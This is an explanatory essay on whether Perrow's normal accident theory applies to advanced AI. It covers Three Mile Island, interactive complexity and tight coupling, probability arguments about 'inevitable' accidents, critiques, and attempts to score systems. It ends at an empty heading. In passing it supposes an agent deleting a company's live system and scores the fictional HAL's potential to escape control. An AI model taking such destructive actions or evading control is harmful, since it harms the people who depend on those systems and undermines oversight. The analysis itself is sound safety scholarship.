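# Is Advanced AI a Normal Accident Technology?

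## What Perrow meant by a normal accident

Normal accident theory explains why some technologies have serious accidents however carefully people design and run them. The American sociologist Charles Perrow set it out in *Normal Accidents* (1984, enlarged in 1999), a book about nuclear reactors, chemical plants, aircraft, ships, dams and other hazardous systems. He argued that when a system has many hidden connections and little room for delay, a few small failures will eventually combine in a way that its designers did not imagine and its operators cannot understand in time. Better training and more safety equipment make such accidents less likely but cannot rule them out, and he concluded that society should give up some of these systems. He meant something narrower by "normal accident" than the phrase suggests, so whether advanced AI is a normal accident technology depends on how he defined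 his terms.

Perrow studied organizations. According to IEEE Spectrum's *A Career That's No Accident*, he had not worked on industrial accidents until a US government commission asked him to help investigate one.

### Three Mile Island

The accident happened on 28 March 1979 at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Water in a sealed, high-pressure loop carried heat from the reactor core to a second loop, where the heat turned water into steam for the turbine. *Book Review*, a summary of Perrow's book for a course at Ohio University, gives his account of the sequence of events.

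The accident began when about a cup of water leaked from seals in the equipment that purifies the second loop. The leak probably set off a false signal that stopped two pumps. With no water moving in the second loop, the turbine shut down and heat began to build up in the reactor. Emergency pumps started, as the designers intended, but two closed valves blocked the water. Workers had shut the valves during maintenance two days before and had not reopened them. Two lights on the control panel indicated that the valves were closed, but a repair tag covered one of them. The operators confirmed that the pumps were running but did not discover the closed valves until eight minutes later.

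The reactor shut itself down, which stopped the chain reaction. But fuel goes on giving off heat for days after a shutdown, and pressure in the sealed loop rose until a relief valve opened to let some water out. The valve should have closed once the pressure dropped, but it stuck open. Over the next 140 minutes, 32,000 gallons escaped, about a third of the cooling water. The panel had a light for this valve too, and it indicated that the valve was closed, but it showed only that the control system had sent a signal to close it. All four failures (the lost pumps, the closed valves, the stuck valve and the misleading light) happened within the first thirteen seconds. Perrow's later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal* (2001), adds that three of the four had occurred before, and that the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone.

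The operators then made things worse. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), Perrow reconstructed what they could see. Pumps had started to inject cold water into the core at high pressure. No instrument measured how much water the core held, so the operators judged it from other readings, chiefly those of the pressurizer, a tank whose cushion of steam absorbs shocks in the pipes. The readings contradicted each other. Pressure in the core was low, as it would be after a leak, but the pressurizer was filling up, as if there were too much water. Standard procedure was never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because a shock wave could then break the pipes. The operators therefore cut the injection back to about half. But the water in the core was turning to steam, and the injected water would have cooled the core. More than half of the core melted. Perrow credits someone who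 arrived about two hours into the accident with the insight that saved the rest of the core.

The operators got little help from the control room equipment. So many alarms were sounding that they had to turn some off. The computer's printer jammed and at one point ran an hour and a half behind events. When a sharp spike in pressure appeared and vanished, the crew attributed it to a faulty instrument, which was a sensible guess because other instruments were faulty that day.

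Babcock & Wilcox, which built the reactor, blamed the operators, and the President's Commission that investigated mostly did too. Perrow disagreed, writing that "The system caused the accident, not the operators", which *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes as typical of him. He called most such mistakes "retrospective errors", because they become errors only once someone knows the outcome. His best evidence comes from after the accident, when Babcock & Wilcox told plants with the same equipment to keep the injection running. Some months later that instruction proved dangerous at another plant, and the next version was close to what operators had followed before the accident.

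The earlier warnings are harder to reconcile with Perrow's account. In September 1977 operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had also cut back the injection while a relief valve stood open, though at low power and without damage to the core. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public utility, had described much the same sequence in a memo that went to the regulator that November and to Babcock & Wilcox the following April. Perrow replied that the regulator received some 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year, and that the one that mattered could be identified only in hindsight. This explains why nobody acted, but the interaction was still foreseeable, since one engineer had foreseen it, even though the operators in the control room were never told.

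### Component failure accidents and system accidents

Perrow distinguished component failure accidents from system accidents, which he also called normal accidents. Both start when a part breaks or a person makes a mistake. In a component failure accident, one or more parts fail and the consequences follow a sequence that somebody anticipated or easily could have. In one of his examples, a crane's cable gives way above a boiler, and the effect of the falling load is predictable. A system accident is "the unanticipated interaction of multiple failures", and for some critical period the people on the spot cannot work out what is happening.

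Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, even if they are rare. He compared them to death, which is normal although each person dies only once. *Book Review* reports his estimates for the American nuclear industry, in which system accidents are a small minority. Plants filed about 3,000 event reports a year. Roughly a tenth of these concerned accidents, which he defined as damage to at least a whole subsystem, and perhaps 5 to 10 percent of the accidents were system accidents, or 15 to 30 a year.

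### Interactive complexity and tight coupling

Two properties make a system prone to normal accidents. The first, interactive complexity, is the degree to which its parts can affect one another in unplanned sequences that are hidden or hard to understand. Perrow illustrates it with the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, which scraped a submerged wreck in the Mississippi. The gash happened to lie where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, leaked past a shaft into the engine room, evaporated there and exploded. The cargo could affect the engines because they were close together, although nobody had designed a path between them.

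*Accidents, Normal* therefore lists proximity as an indicator of complexity. Another is common-mode connections, in which several parts depend on the same thing. If a heat exchanger serves two subsystems, for instance, its failure disturbs both, and operators see two sets of symptoms mixed together. In complex systems, subsystems also interlock, controls affect one another, and there are unintended feedback loops. Substitutes for materials and specialized staff are hard to find. Information is indirect. At Three Mile Island, for example, a light showed the signal sent to a valve when operators needed to know the valve's actual position. People also only partly understand the process itself. The designers of that reactor had not conceived that the zirconium around its fuel might react with the water.

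Perrow uses "linear" as the opposite of "complex." Building a fighter plane is difficult, but he counts it as linear because its steps follow an order that people planned and can see. Linear interactions predominate in all systems. They may make up 90 percent of the interactions in a system prone to system accidents, compared with 99 percent in a safer one.

Safety equipment can add complexity. Engineers duplicate parts or checks, a practice called redundancy, so that one can fail without harm. Perrow drew on E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who argued that these extra components had become the main source of common-mode failures, in which several parts fail together because they depend on the same thing. The extra components were also the industry's main defense against such failures.

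Tight coupling is the absence of slack between parts, so that a disturbance in one reaches the next before anyone can intervene. Slack means spare time, stock, capacity or alternative routes. A tightly coupled process cannot wait, its steps come in a fixed order, and only one method reaches the goal. It has little to spare in supplies, equipment or staff. Designers must build in buffers and substitutes beforehand, because people will find few once trouble starts. The steam generators at Three Mile Island could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 minutes in other makers' designs. The crew could still improvise a little, and kept the coolant moving with two pumps not designed for the purpose, one of which ran for days.

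### The chart

In the 1981 article Perrow still used "highly interactive" and "tightly coupled" as names for the same thing. The book separated them, which allowed him to draw a chart with interactions on one axis, from linear to complex, and coupling on the other, from loose to tight. Some of his placements are these:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Railways, dams, power grids | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
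| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, most manufacturing, the post office | Universities, research firms, mines |

A university is complex because departments, students and committees affect one another in ways that no one plans. But a colleague can stand in for an absent teacher, a dean can delay or retract a bad decision, and students can take many courses in a different order, so surprises do little damage and are sometimes welcome. A railway is simpler, and the staff can usually see what has stopped and what it will hold up. But trains share a track and cannot go around an obstacle, so a stoppage spreads quickly. In a nuclear plant, parts can affect one another in ways that no one planned, and there is little slack to keep a problem from spreading.

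The axes have no units, and Perrow placed systems on them by judgment. A system's position can also change. Air traffic control was more tightly coupled before separation rules and narrow routes put more room between aircraft. Perrow thought that almost all systems that started out complex and tightly coupled had become more linear or more loosely coupled in some way.

### Who should decide in an emergency

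Systems in the top right corner of the chart are also hard to manage because they need both decentralized decisions and central control. When failures interact in unexpected ways, the operators nearest to them have the best chance of understanding them, so those operators need the freedom to make their own diagnosis and depart from the manual. But when a disturbance spreads within seconds, there is no time to consult, and one operator's remedy may upset a part of the plant that the operator cannot see. Only people at the top have a view of the whole plant, so everyone else must follow their orders or the written procedure at once.

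Managers can run a railway centrally because they know the likely sequences of events in advance. A university can leave decisions to its departments because a mistake in one seldom does serious harm to the others. Perrow wrote that a nuclear plant needs both central control and local decision-making, but that he and his colleagues could find no way to combine them. Designers and managers mostly favored central control, in his view because they preferred to keep power at the top. He saw no remedy short of a massive redesign that would make the plant less efficient. He also worried that a society might instead keep its dangerous systems and run them through authoritarian organizations.

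### The disasters Perrow left out

Perrow did not count most of the famous industrial disasters as normal accidents. In 2001 he excluded the gas leak at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. In each of them, he wrote, designers, managers and workers had made large and avoidable mistakes. *Challenger* is the clearest case, because engineers argued against the launch and managers overrode them. Perrow saw that decision as a straightforward exercise of organizational power.

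Bhopal killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people, so the exclusion has nothing to do with scale. Perrow separated the way an accident comes about from a system's catastrophic potential, which is the harm its worst credible accident could do, including to bystanders and future generations. An accident also needs bad luck to do that much harm. The US government counted 17 releases in American plants over 20 years that could have been as deadly as Bhopal, but the wind, the nearby population and the lack of warning never combined in the same way.

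In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) made the exclusion part of the definition: in a normal accident "everyone tries very hard to play safe", but failures still interact and cascade. He now ruled out the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill and the Fukushima nuclear disaster as well. TEPCO, the company that ran Fukushima, had just admitted that it had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. A year earlier, the abstract of his article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists had presented Fukushima as an example of what "normal" accidents lead to. The reactors were as complex and tightly coupled in 2012 as in 2011, so his verdict must have depended on how the company had behaved.

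This makes the theory more precise and also harder to test. Investigators who look for negligence after an accident will nearly always find some, as Perrow himself complained, and they rarely check whether plants without accidents were just as careless. A strict reader could disqualify almost every case on those grounds. A lenient one could call any muddle normal. The way to limit both is to put the same four questions to each accident and to answer them separately, as one can for Three Mile Island:

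1. Did several failures interact? Four did.
2. Was the interaction unforeseen, and incomprehensible at the time? It was for the operators, although an engineer elsewhere had described it on paper.
3. Was there too little slack to stop it? The first failures left only seconds. The relief valve, however, stood open for more than two hours, which was time enough for anyone who understood the problem, so the shortage of time was partly a shortage of understanding.
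4. Had the organization made a serious effort at safety? Perrow conceded in 2001 that people at all levels of the company did not appear to have tried very hard. He held that an accident would have come eventually even if they had, but on his later definition the accident that gave rise to the theory does not clearly qualify as a normal one.

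## The theoretical argument that AI systems will have normal accidents

Perrow worked back from past accidents to the systems that produced them. Since 2016, several scholars have instead used his theory to predict accidents with AI systems, most of which have not happened yet. They look at how people build and use these systems and find the two properties Perrow named, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Their argument depends on analogies with older disasters and on general features of the technology.

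These scholars use "normal" as Perrow did. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay *AI as Normal Technology* uses the word in almost the opposite sense, treating AI as an ordinary technology that will change society over decades and stay mostly under the control of people and organizations.

### From weapons to AI in general

The argument began with weapons that choose their own targets. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, argued that the damage such a weapon could do before somebody stopped it depends on how hazardous its task is and how long a person takes to correct a failure. That time depends on the kind of human control. A semi-autonomous system stops after each task and waits for approval, a supervised system continues unless someone intervenes, and a fully autonomous system works where nobody can watch it and step in. Each approval gives someone a chance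 to notice a fault, so a military that removes the approvals removes what Perrow calls slack. Scharre added that engineers cannot test a complex weapon under all conditions because its parts can interact with each other and their surroundings in too many ways. Stephanie Carvin took up normal accidents in autonomous weapons the following year.

Maas (2018), in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, extended the argument to AI in general and gave four grounds for it. The first is opacity. Nobody can formally prove how a large neural network will behave or test it in every situation it will face. Opacity also makes it harder to learn from near-accidents, because operators may not know what one would look like. The second ground is speed. AI systems in financial markets, in computer networks and on battlefields may act faster than the nuclear plants Perrow had in mind, and a person watching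 may be unable to stop an error in time. Automatic safeguards add complexity, as Perrow had warned, and they also encourage people to trust the system without checking it.

The third ground is that developers, trainers and operators have objectives besides safety. A team close to a deadline may not want to report a small anomaly, and a company may keep an incident to itself for fear of revealing how its model works. The fourth is competition, which forces rivals to act faster and on poorer information. Some rivals will also try to hack or deceive the system. *AI Accidents*, a 2021 brief from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, similarly lists fast operation, complexity and competitive pressure as factors that make accidents more likely.

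Maas allowed two exceptions, neither of which applies on a battlefield. When a court uses an algorithm to help decide sentences, bias in the algorithm does real harm, but people still carry out the decisions at their own pace and have time to look for errors. In healthcare, transport and critical infrastructure, everyone involved wants the system to be safe, which may lead competitors to share what they learn.

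The exception for slow decisions is more important than its brief treatment suggests. Perrow could place a nuclear plant on his chart because its reactor does much the same job every day. The same AI model might summarize case files for a judge in one office, with plenty of slack, and block network traffic in another, with hardly any. So the argument applies to particular uses of AI, and "AI" as a whole has no single place on the chart. In the body of his paper, Maas stays within this limit and expects only that many AI systems will show "at least some propensity" to normal accidents. His abstract goes further and calls large cascading errors inevitable.

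### The premises

Put together from these papers and the ones that followed, the argument runs like this:

1. People cannot foresee or follow all the interactions inside an advanced AI system, or between the system and its surroundings. Scharre supplied this premise for weapons and Maas for machine learning. Chan added in 2021 that models can do badly on data unlike the data they learned from.
2. Many AI systems act too fast, and with too few pauses, for people to stop a fault from spreading. This also comes from Scharre and Maas.
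3. The organizations that run these systems will keep them fast and complex, because a rival would otherwise overtake them. Scharre made the point about armies, and Maas about companies as well.
4. In a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, no design or management can remove the chance of a serious accident. This is Perrow's own claim.
5. People will run such systems in large numbers or for a long time. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, emphasized the numbers. Few people can build a reactor, but anyone with an ordinary computer can run some AI models.
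6. Therefore some AI systems will have normal accidents.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which writers on AI mainly take from Perrow and illustrate. For example, *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) combines Perrow's theory with others in a framework for assessing the risks of particular applications.

The third premise is awkward for a different reason. By 2012 Perrow was reserving the term "normal accident" for accidents in which everyone had tried very hard to be safe. If a company skips its tests to beat a competitor to market and an accident follows, that accident fails the fourth of the four questions. Competition therefore makes AI accidents more likely, but the accidents it causes are not always normal ones. It does support the argument when careful organizations have to work against each other. Scharre pointed out that everyone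 at a nuclear plant wants it to run safely, while a weapon has an enemy who wants it to fail. Two opposing automated systems may also react to each other in a sequence that neither side planned, and neither side will show the other its code beforehand.

### What has changed since 2023

The second premise was weak when Bianchi and colleagues submitted their essay in September 2022. They redrew Perrow's chart and placed the AI of the day among complex but loosely coupled systems, and future AI among complex and tightly coupled ones. They classed current AI as loosely coupled because "Few systems pipe models together". Their example of a large model was GPT-3, which produced text for a person to read. The placement was debatable even then, because they also noted that many language applications were already chains of models in which an early error carried through to the end.

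Since then, developers have built AI agents. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) date the first advanced assistants, which plan and carry out sequences of actions for a user, to the second half of 2023, and expect knock-on effects once many of them interact. An agent uses the result of one step as the input to the next, and some steps change files, send messages or spend money. Previously, a person read the model's output and decided what to do with it, which gave the system slack that often nobody had planned.

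A chain of models is not necessarily tightly coupled. It has slack, in Perrow's sense, if an agent's work can wait overnight, someone has a backup of the files, or another tool can do the same job. People can also restore slack. In one of Bianchi and colleagues' examples, a language model controls a car's brakes and steering, and they suggest loosening the connection with a screen that asks the user to confirm each operation, although a driver would have little time to read it. Their reason for calling AI loosely coupled therefore no longer holds in general, but how much slack an agent has depends on the permissions and checks its users choose.

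The incidents in their essay give the theory little support. In one, a translation system turned "Good morning" into "Attack them", and police arrested an innocent man without checking the translation. Anyone could have anticipated that sequence, which makes it a component failure accident.

### What "inevitable" can mean

The word "inevitable" appears throughout this literature and has reached policy discussions. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) warns that powerful AI in critical infrastructure brings an "inevitable risk" of serious incidents, which means only that the chance of one is above zero. Scharre made the stronger claim that failures in complex systems may be unlikely but are inevitable "over a long enough time horizon". He compared them to a lottery, in which each ticket has almost no chance of winning but somebody wins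 because so many people play.

If a system has probability p of an accident in any one year, it gets through that year safely with probability 1 − p. It gets through n years safely with probability (1 − p)^n, provided that p stays the same and one year does not affect the next. The probability of at least one accident in n years is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The same formula works for n separate systems in a single year, or for any mixture of systems and years.

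| Chance of an accident per system per year | One system, 50 years | 1,000 systems, one year | 1,000 systems, 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 10% | 99% |
| 0.0001% | 0.005% | 0.1% | 5% |

The word "inevitable" is fair for the upper right of this table but misleading for the lower left. We can't use Perrow's theory to determine which row a given AI system belongs in. The theory implies only that p will stay above zero, and perhaps that it is higher for complex and tightly coupled systems than for others.

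A system's failure rate depends heavily on what is counted as a chance to fail. Scharre's example is the Patriot, an American air defense system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It fired on eleven occasions, so its friendly-fire rate was 18 percent per firing. But 60 Patriot batteries were in the field while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, and a Pentagon advisory board put the number of possible encounters in the millions. The rate per possible encounter was therefore roughly one in a million.

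If a system has the same chance of an accident each year, however small, the probability that it has at least one approaches 100 percent as the years pass. This is true of a bakery as well as a nuclear plant, so long-run inevitability cannot be what distinguishes normal accidents. Perrow's argument also requires a floor, a level above zero below which safety work cannot push the annual chance because each new safeguard adds complexity. Without a floor, the accident may never happen. If engineers started with a 1 percent chance and halved it every year, the probability of even one accident over all future years would stay just under 2 percent. Whether AI has such a floor is an empirical question, and it is harder to answer because developers keep replacing the systems. A new model may be safer or more dangerous than the last one, but it starts with no operating record.

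The table also assumes that systems fail independently, which copies of the same AI model may not do. Scharre worried that a fault in one autonomous weapon would be present in every other weapon of its type. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the same point about institutions that depend on shared models. In the extreme case, 1,000 copies, each with a 0.1 percent chance of an accident per year, always fail together. The chance of any accident in a year is then 0.1 percent instead of 63 percent, but all 1,000 copies have accidents at once. The average number of accidents per year is one in both cases.

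None of this gives the probability of a catastrophe. Most accidents are much less severe than the worst a system could cause, and Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each step from a first failure to a wider disaster needs its own evidence. A high figure in the table may describe a case in which one or two companies out of a thousand lose a day's work.

### Whether better design could prevent these accidents

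The most thorough attack on the fourth premise predates the AI papers. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) argues from engineering that the risk of accidents depends on a system's design, not its industry, because engineers usually decide how complex and tightly coupled the system will be. The paper agrees with Perrow that redundancy often fails and sometimes causes accidents, but disputes his treatment of it as the main way to make systems safer. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, separate parts that do not need to be connected, or fit interlocks that block a dangerous action, and several of these methods make a system simpler. The paper attributes the safety of air traffic control partly to its designers' decision to divide the sky into sectors that hardly affect one another.

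They also accused Perrow of confusing reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it meets its specification, whereas safety is the absence of unacceptable losses and is a property of the whole system. Their example is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that NASA lost in 1999. When its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a brief false signal, as engineers knew they would. The software treated the signal as contact with the ground, as specified, and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. No part had failed, but the designers had not considered how the legs and the software would affect each other.

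This is a good criticism of Perrow's definition, which requires several failures to interact, but it does not make AI seem safer. An AI agent may likewise follow its instructions, use tools that all work properly and still cause a loss that nobody foresaw. A strict reading of the first of the four questions would exclude both that case and the Mars lander, though both are closer to what worried Perrow than a broken cable is.

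Leveson and colleagues support their argument with accident records. Perrow classed nuclear weapons and airliners as complex and tightly coupled systems, yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident in more than 60 years and airliners rarely crash. Mining, which he thought less prone to system accidents, has always been dangerous. The nuclear record is weaker evidence than it sounds, because even if the chance of an accidental detonation had been 1 percent a year, there would have been a 55 percent chance of none in 60 years. Aviation is a better counterexample because there have been few accidents over a huge number of flights, so any unavoidable risk of flying must be very low.

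Other researchers have since applied this engineering tradition, known as system safety, to AI. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) draws seven lessons from it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) disputes the idea that disasters come from interactions nobody could have foreseen. It argues that in cases such as Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima, Bhopal and *Challenger*, people knew about the hazards and did not act on them. But Perrow himself counted only Three Mile Island among these as a normal accident, so the disagreement is smaller than it appears. *Machine Failing* (2024) gives a military example from 1991, when an Iraqi missile killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia because a Patriot battery's software lost precision the longer it ran. Specialists knew about the fault and had already written a correction, but did not treat it as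 urgent. If most AI accidents turn out like this one, normal accident theory will explain few of them.

The best defense of Perrow starts with two points his critics concede. Leveson and colleagues agree that more complex systems are likely to have more accidents, and that engineers often reject simple, loosely coupled designs because they are less efficient. Perrow himself listed radical redesign as one option for a dangerous system. The remaining dispute is whether organizations will give up efficiency for a safer design, and with AI that efficiency is often the reason for using it.

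Designers also have limited control over how the parts of a trained model interact. Engineers decide which pipes connect in a chemical plant, but in a neural network they choose only the general structure, the data and the training method. The training process then sets the billions of numerical values that determine what affects what. Kroll and colleagues say that treating a foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which many products depend, as a single component only seems to reduce interactions. The model combines a great many parts, inputs and human decisions, and no engineer can separate them the way air traffic planners divided the airspace.

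The objection is still strong outside the model. An article on AIhub, a website about AI research, argues that what looks like an autonomous decision can always be traced to choices people made. If an agent deletes the live system that a company's customers depend on, someone gave it permission to delete things and someone put it to work there. Removing the permission would have been easy. This is the strongest reason to think that many agent accidents are preventable, although tracing an accident to a choice does not show that the choice looked wrong at the time. Perrow complained that investigators judged operators in hindsight, and the same complaint applies to judging designers.

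### Whether organizations could be reliable enough

The other main objection comes from researchers who studied organizations that seemed to run hazardous systems with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear plants. They called these high-reliability organizations. Dietterich (2018) applied their findings to AI in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, which summarizes five habits of these organizations. They study every near miss and treat a quiet period as a sign that they are not looking hard enough. They keep people with different expertise so that somebody will question the obvious explanation. A small group always knows the current state of the operation. Teams practice improvising, and anyone may raise an alarm and halt the work.

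Dietterich proposed that people and AI systems should together form a highly reliable organization. For example, AI systems could monitor their own behavior for anomalies and use several different models so that no single model's error decides the outcome. He also argued that nobody should deploy AI where the organization around it cannot become highly reliable. Police in South Wales had used face recognition at 15 public events, where it led them to 234 people with outstanding warrants but also raised 2,451 false alarms, so 91 percent of its alarms were wrong. He thought a police force could cope with that rate if staff checked every alarm, but an officer with a body camera facing someone believed to be armed could not.

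Leveson and colleagues reject much of Perrow's argument, but they also give the best reply to the appeal to high-reliability organizations. The organizations in the original studies had nearly complete technical knowledge of their work, and their technology hardly changed. Air traffic control had stayed essentially the same for 30 years. The researchers watched aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a captain could postpone a landing and few other goals competed with safety. They had also picked organizations for their good safety records, so the studies don't show that the organizations' habits produced those records. The US Navy's SUBSAFE program comes closest to a real success, with no submarine lost to a failure of hull integrity in 45 years. But it covers only flooding and recovery from it, and the Navy has no competitors to beat to market.

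AI developers have neither of the two main advantages, because they do not fully understand how their models work and the assistants that Gabriel and colleagues describe have existed only since 2023. An AI company can still copy the habits, and studying near misses is worth doing whether or not it leads to a record like the Navy's. But the cases that inspired the idea do not show that these habits would be enough for a technology that its operators only partly understand and keep changing. The criticism does not undermine Dietterich's limit on deployment, because the limit does not assume that every organization can succeed. In practice, it restricts much the same uses that Maas worried about, where a decision takes effect before anyone has time to check it.

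## Attempts to measure complexity and coupling

Perrow placed systems on his chart by judgment, and most writers on AI have done the same. Hopkins objected in *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999) that the theory's concepts are so ill-defined that nobody can tell which accidents it covers. Sammarco, in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* (2005), quotes the central complaint, "the absence of criteria for measuring complexity and coupling". Without criteria, anyone can look at a system after an accident, find a hidden connection and a shortage of time, and call it complex and tightly coupled. If a similar system runs safely for decades, the same person can decide that it was simpler or more loosely coupled than it looked.

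Researchers have classified the same systems in opposite ways. Those who studied high-reliability organizations described air traffic control and aircraft carriers as complex, tightly coupled systems with very few accidents, which would count against Perrow's theory. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, classed them as neither complex nor tightly coupled, so their safety seems to support it. Dulac and colleagues give good engineering reasons, but both sides knew the safety records before they classified the systems. Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, doubt that any evidence could disprove the theory, partly because a system with a clean record could still have a normal accident later.

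Assigning scores before any accident would remove much of this freedom. The theory would then predict that systems with high scores have more accidents, which anyone could check. *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) noted that there had been very few tests of any kind in the 17 years since Perrow's book.

### Oil refineries

Frederick Wolf tested the theory on US oil refineries in a doctoral dissertation completed in 2000. He studied 36 refineries that operated between 1992 and 1997. He described each as a set of process units joined by pipes, with nodes where units and pipes meet and where staff monitor readings such as flow, temperature and pressure. His complexity index is the largest number of different states that the whole refinery could be in:

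C = Q₁ × Q₂ × … × Q_N

N is the number of readings in the refinery, and each Q is the number of states one reading can take. Suppose every reading can be low, normal or high. A node with three readings has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible states, two such nodes together have 729, and ten have about 200 trillion.

Wolf judged coupling more coarsely, by the type of process. He classified continuous production as tightly coupled, because its steps come in a fixed order and cannot be delayed, and batch production as more loosely coupled. According to Sammarco's summary, refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more accidental releases of hazardous materials and more fires and explosions.

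This is fairly direct evidence for Perrow, because the scores came from how the plants were built and run, not from their accidents. But the index is a poor match for interactive complexity. Each extra reading multiplies it, so it mostly reflects how many things a refinery has to monitor. The formula doesn't depend on whether the parts affect one another. If someone counted two neighboring refineries as one plant, the index would be at least the product of the two, even if no pipe joined them. Large refineries also have more equipment that can leak or catch fire, so the finding may be partly an effect of size. It also covers a single industry and concerns releases and fires in general, most of which could be component failure accidents.

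A later study by Wolf, *Normal accident theory validated* (2002), examined 70 US refineries from 1993 to 1997 and found a statistically significant link between a refinery's financial resources and its accidental releases (p ≈ 0.01). Wolf suggested that tight coupling may come from managers' budget decisions as well as from the process itself. If so, a change in budget can move a refinery on Perrow's chart even if its equipment stays the same.

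*Resource Availability, Commitment and Environmental Reliability & Safety*, a study of 70 refineries over the same years, controlled for complexity and coupling and found the same link, as well as one between resources and the rate of workplace injuries. Investment in health, environment and safety was not significantly related to either releases or injuries. Perrow might have expected this, since he thought safety equipment adds complexity. But refineries may also spend more after accidents, which would hide any benefit, and a sample of 70 can easily miss a modest effect.

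### A lighting system in two versions

Sammarco, an engineer at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, worked on mine safety, where machines had begun to move or start up unexpectedly. He wanted a measure that would work for computer-controlled equipment in general. He proposed drawing a system's requirements as a graph, with points for variables and arrows showing which variables depend on others. A line of dominoes gives a graph with a single path, while the paths in a more complex system branch, rejoin and loop back.

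He chose three of Perrow's 13 attributes that he could read off such a graph: how interconnected the system is, how many parts depend on the same thing, and how many inputs control a given part. He proposed 15 measures of them. The best known is cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe devised in 1976 for computer programs. It counts the independent paths through a graph as e − n + 2, where e is the number of links and n the number of points.

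For the test, 32 volunteers from the institute ran a computer simulation of an office lighting system. The system had sensors for motion, daylight and the door, and adjusted two groups of lights according to whether anyone was in the room. Each volunteer did three tasks on a simpler version of the system and the same three on a more complex version, with half the volunteers following one order and half another. After each task they rated how predictable, observable and usable the system was on a scale from 1 to 5. Observers who did not know the purpose of the study took notes, which counted for 30 percent of the final score. Sammarco discarded the ratings of four volunteers who gave almost uniformly high marks that contradicted the observers' notes.

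The more complex version did worse on all three ratings. The gap was widest for predictability, where the median was about 2.5 for the complex version in every task and between 4.4 and 5 for the simple one. Five of the 15 graph measures met Sammarco's threshold, a correlation of at least 0.25 in a joint analysis of the measures and the ratings. Higher values on these five measures went with lower ratings.

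| What it indicates | Graph measure | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Interconnectedness | Independent paths around one critical variable | 0.54 |
| Dependence on the same thing | Links leaving a point | 0.32 |
| Multiple controls | Changes of state that one input causes | 0.32 |
| Interconnectedness | Independent paths in the whole task | 0.29 |
| Multiple controls | Links entering a point | 0.27 |

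The experiment shows that people find a system harder to predict when its graph is more tangled, which is part of what Perrow claimed. It provides little evidence about which measure is best, because three tasks in two versions give only six graphs to compare. Sammarco also cautioned that most of his volunteers were technical staff, that he had tested only one system, and that nobody could predict outcomes from the numbers alone. The experiment involved no accidents, so it doesn't show whether a confusing system is also dangerous. It also didn't measure coupling, because none of the three attributes concerns slack.

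### Scores for AI systems

Williams and Yampolskiy proposed a way to score AI applications before they fail. An assessor lists everything the AI can affect, rates the coupling and the interactions around each item, and reads the risk of a system accident from a table:

| Coupling | Linear interactions | Moderate | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Medium | High | Catastrophic |
| Medium | Low | Medium | High |
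| Low | Low | Low | Medium |

If the result is medium or worse, they recommend simplifying the system around the AI and adding central control, although they write that centralization increases coupling. The assessor separately records how long an output takes to have an effect, how visible the system's state is, how often a person checks it and how easily that person could correct a fault. The assessor also rates the energy in the system, how well people understand the technology and the worst damage someone malicious could do with it.

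They tried the method on a robot vacuum cleaner, on the fictional computer HAL 9000 from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and on Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users manipulated into posting hate speech in 2016. They rated the risk of a system accident from Tay's tweets as "catastrophic", one level above the risk from HAL's control of the spaceship's life support. In a separate table, they rated the potential damage from both as low because neither involves much energy, even though a life support failure could kill the whole crew. Perrow distinguished the chance of a system accident from the harm it could do, and calling the risk "catastrophic" blurs that distinction.

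Williams and Yampolskiy concede that the difference between linear and complex interactions is "ultimately subjective", and they use coarse categories for coupling because finer ones would be arbitrary. Hindsight also affected their scores. They rated HAL's potential to escape control at level 2 when they took the plot into account, but at level 0 when they judged it as its engineers would have. The framework is useful as a checklist because it prompts assessors to ask who is watching and how quickly they could act. As a measurement, it has the weakness Hopkins complained of, because two assessors could score the same system differently without either being wrong.

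### How consistently agents behave

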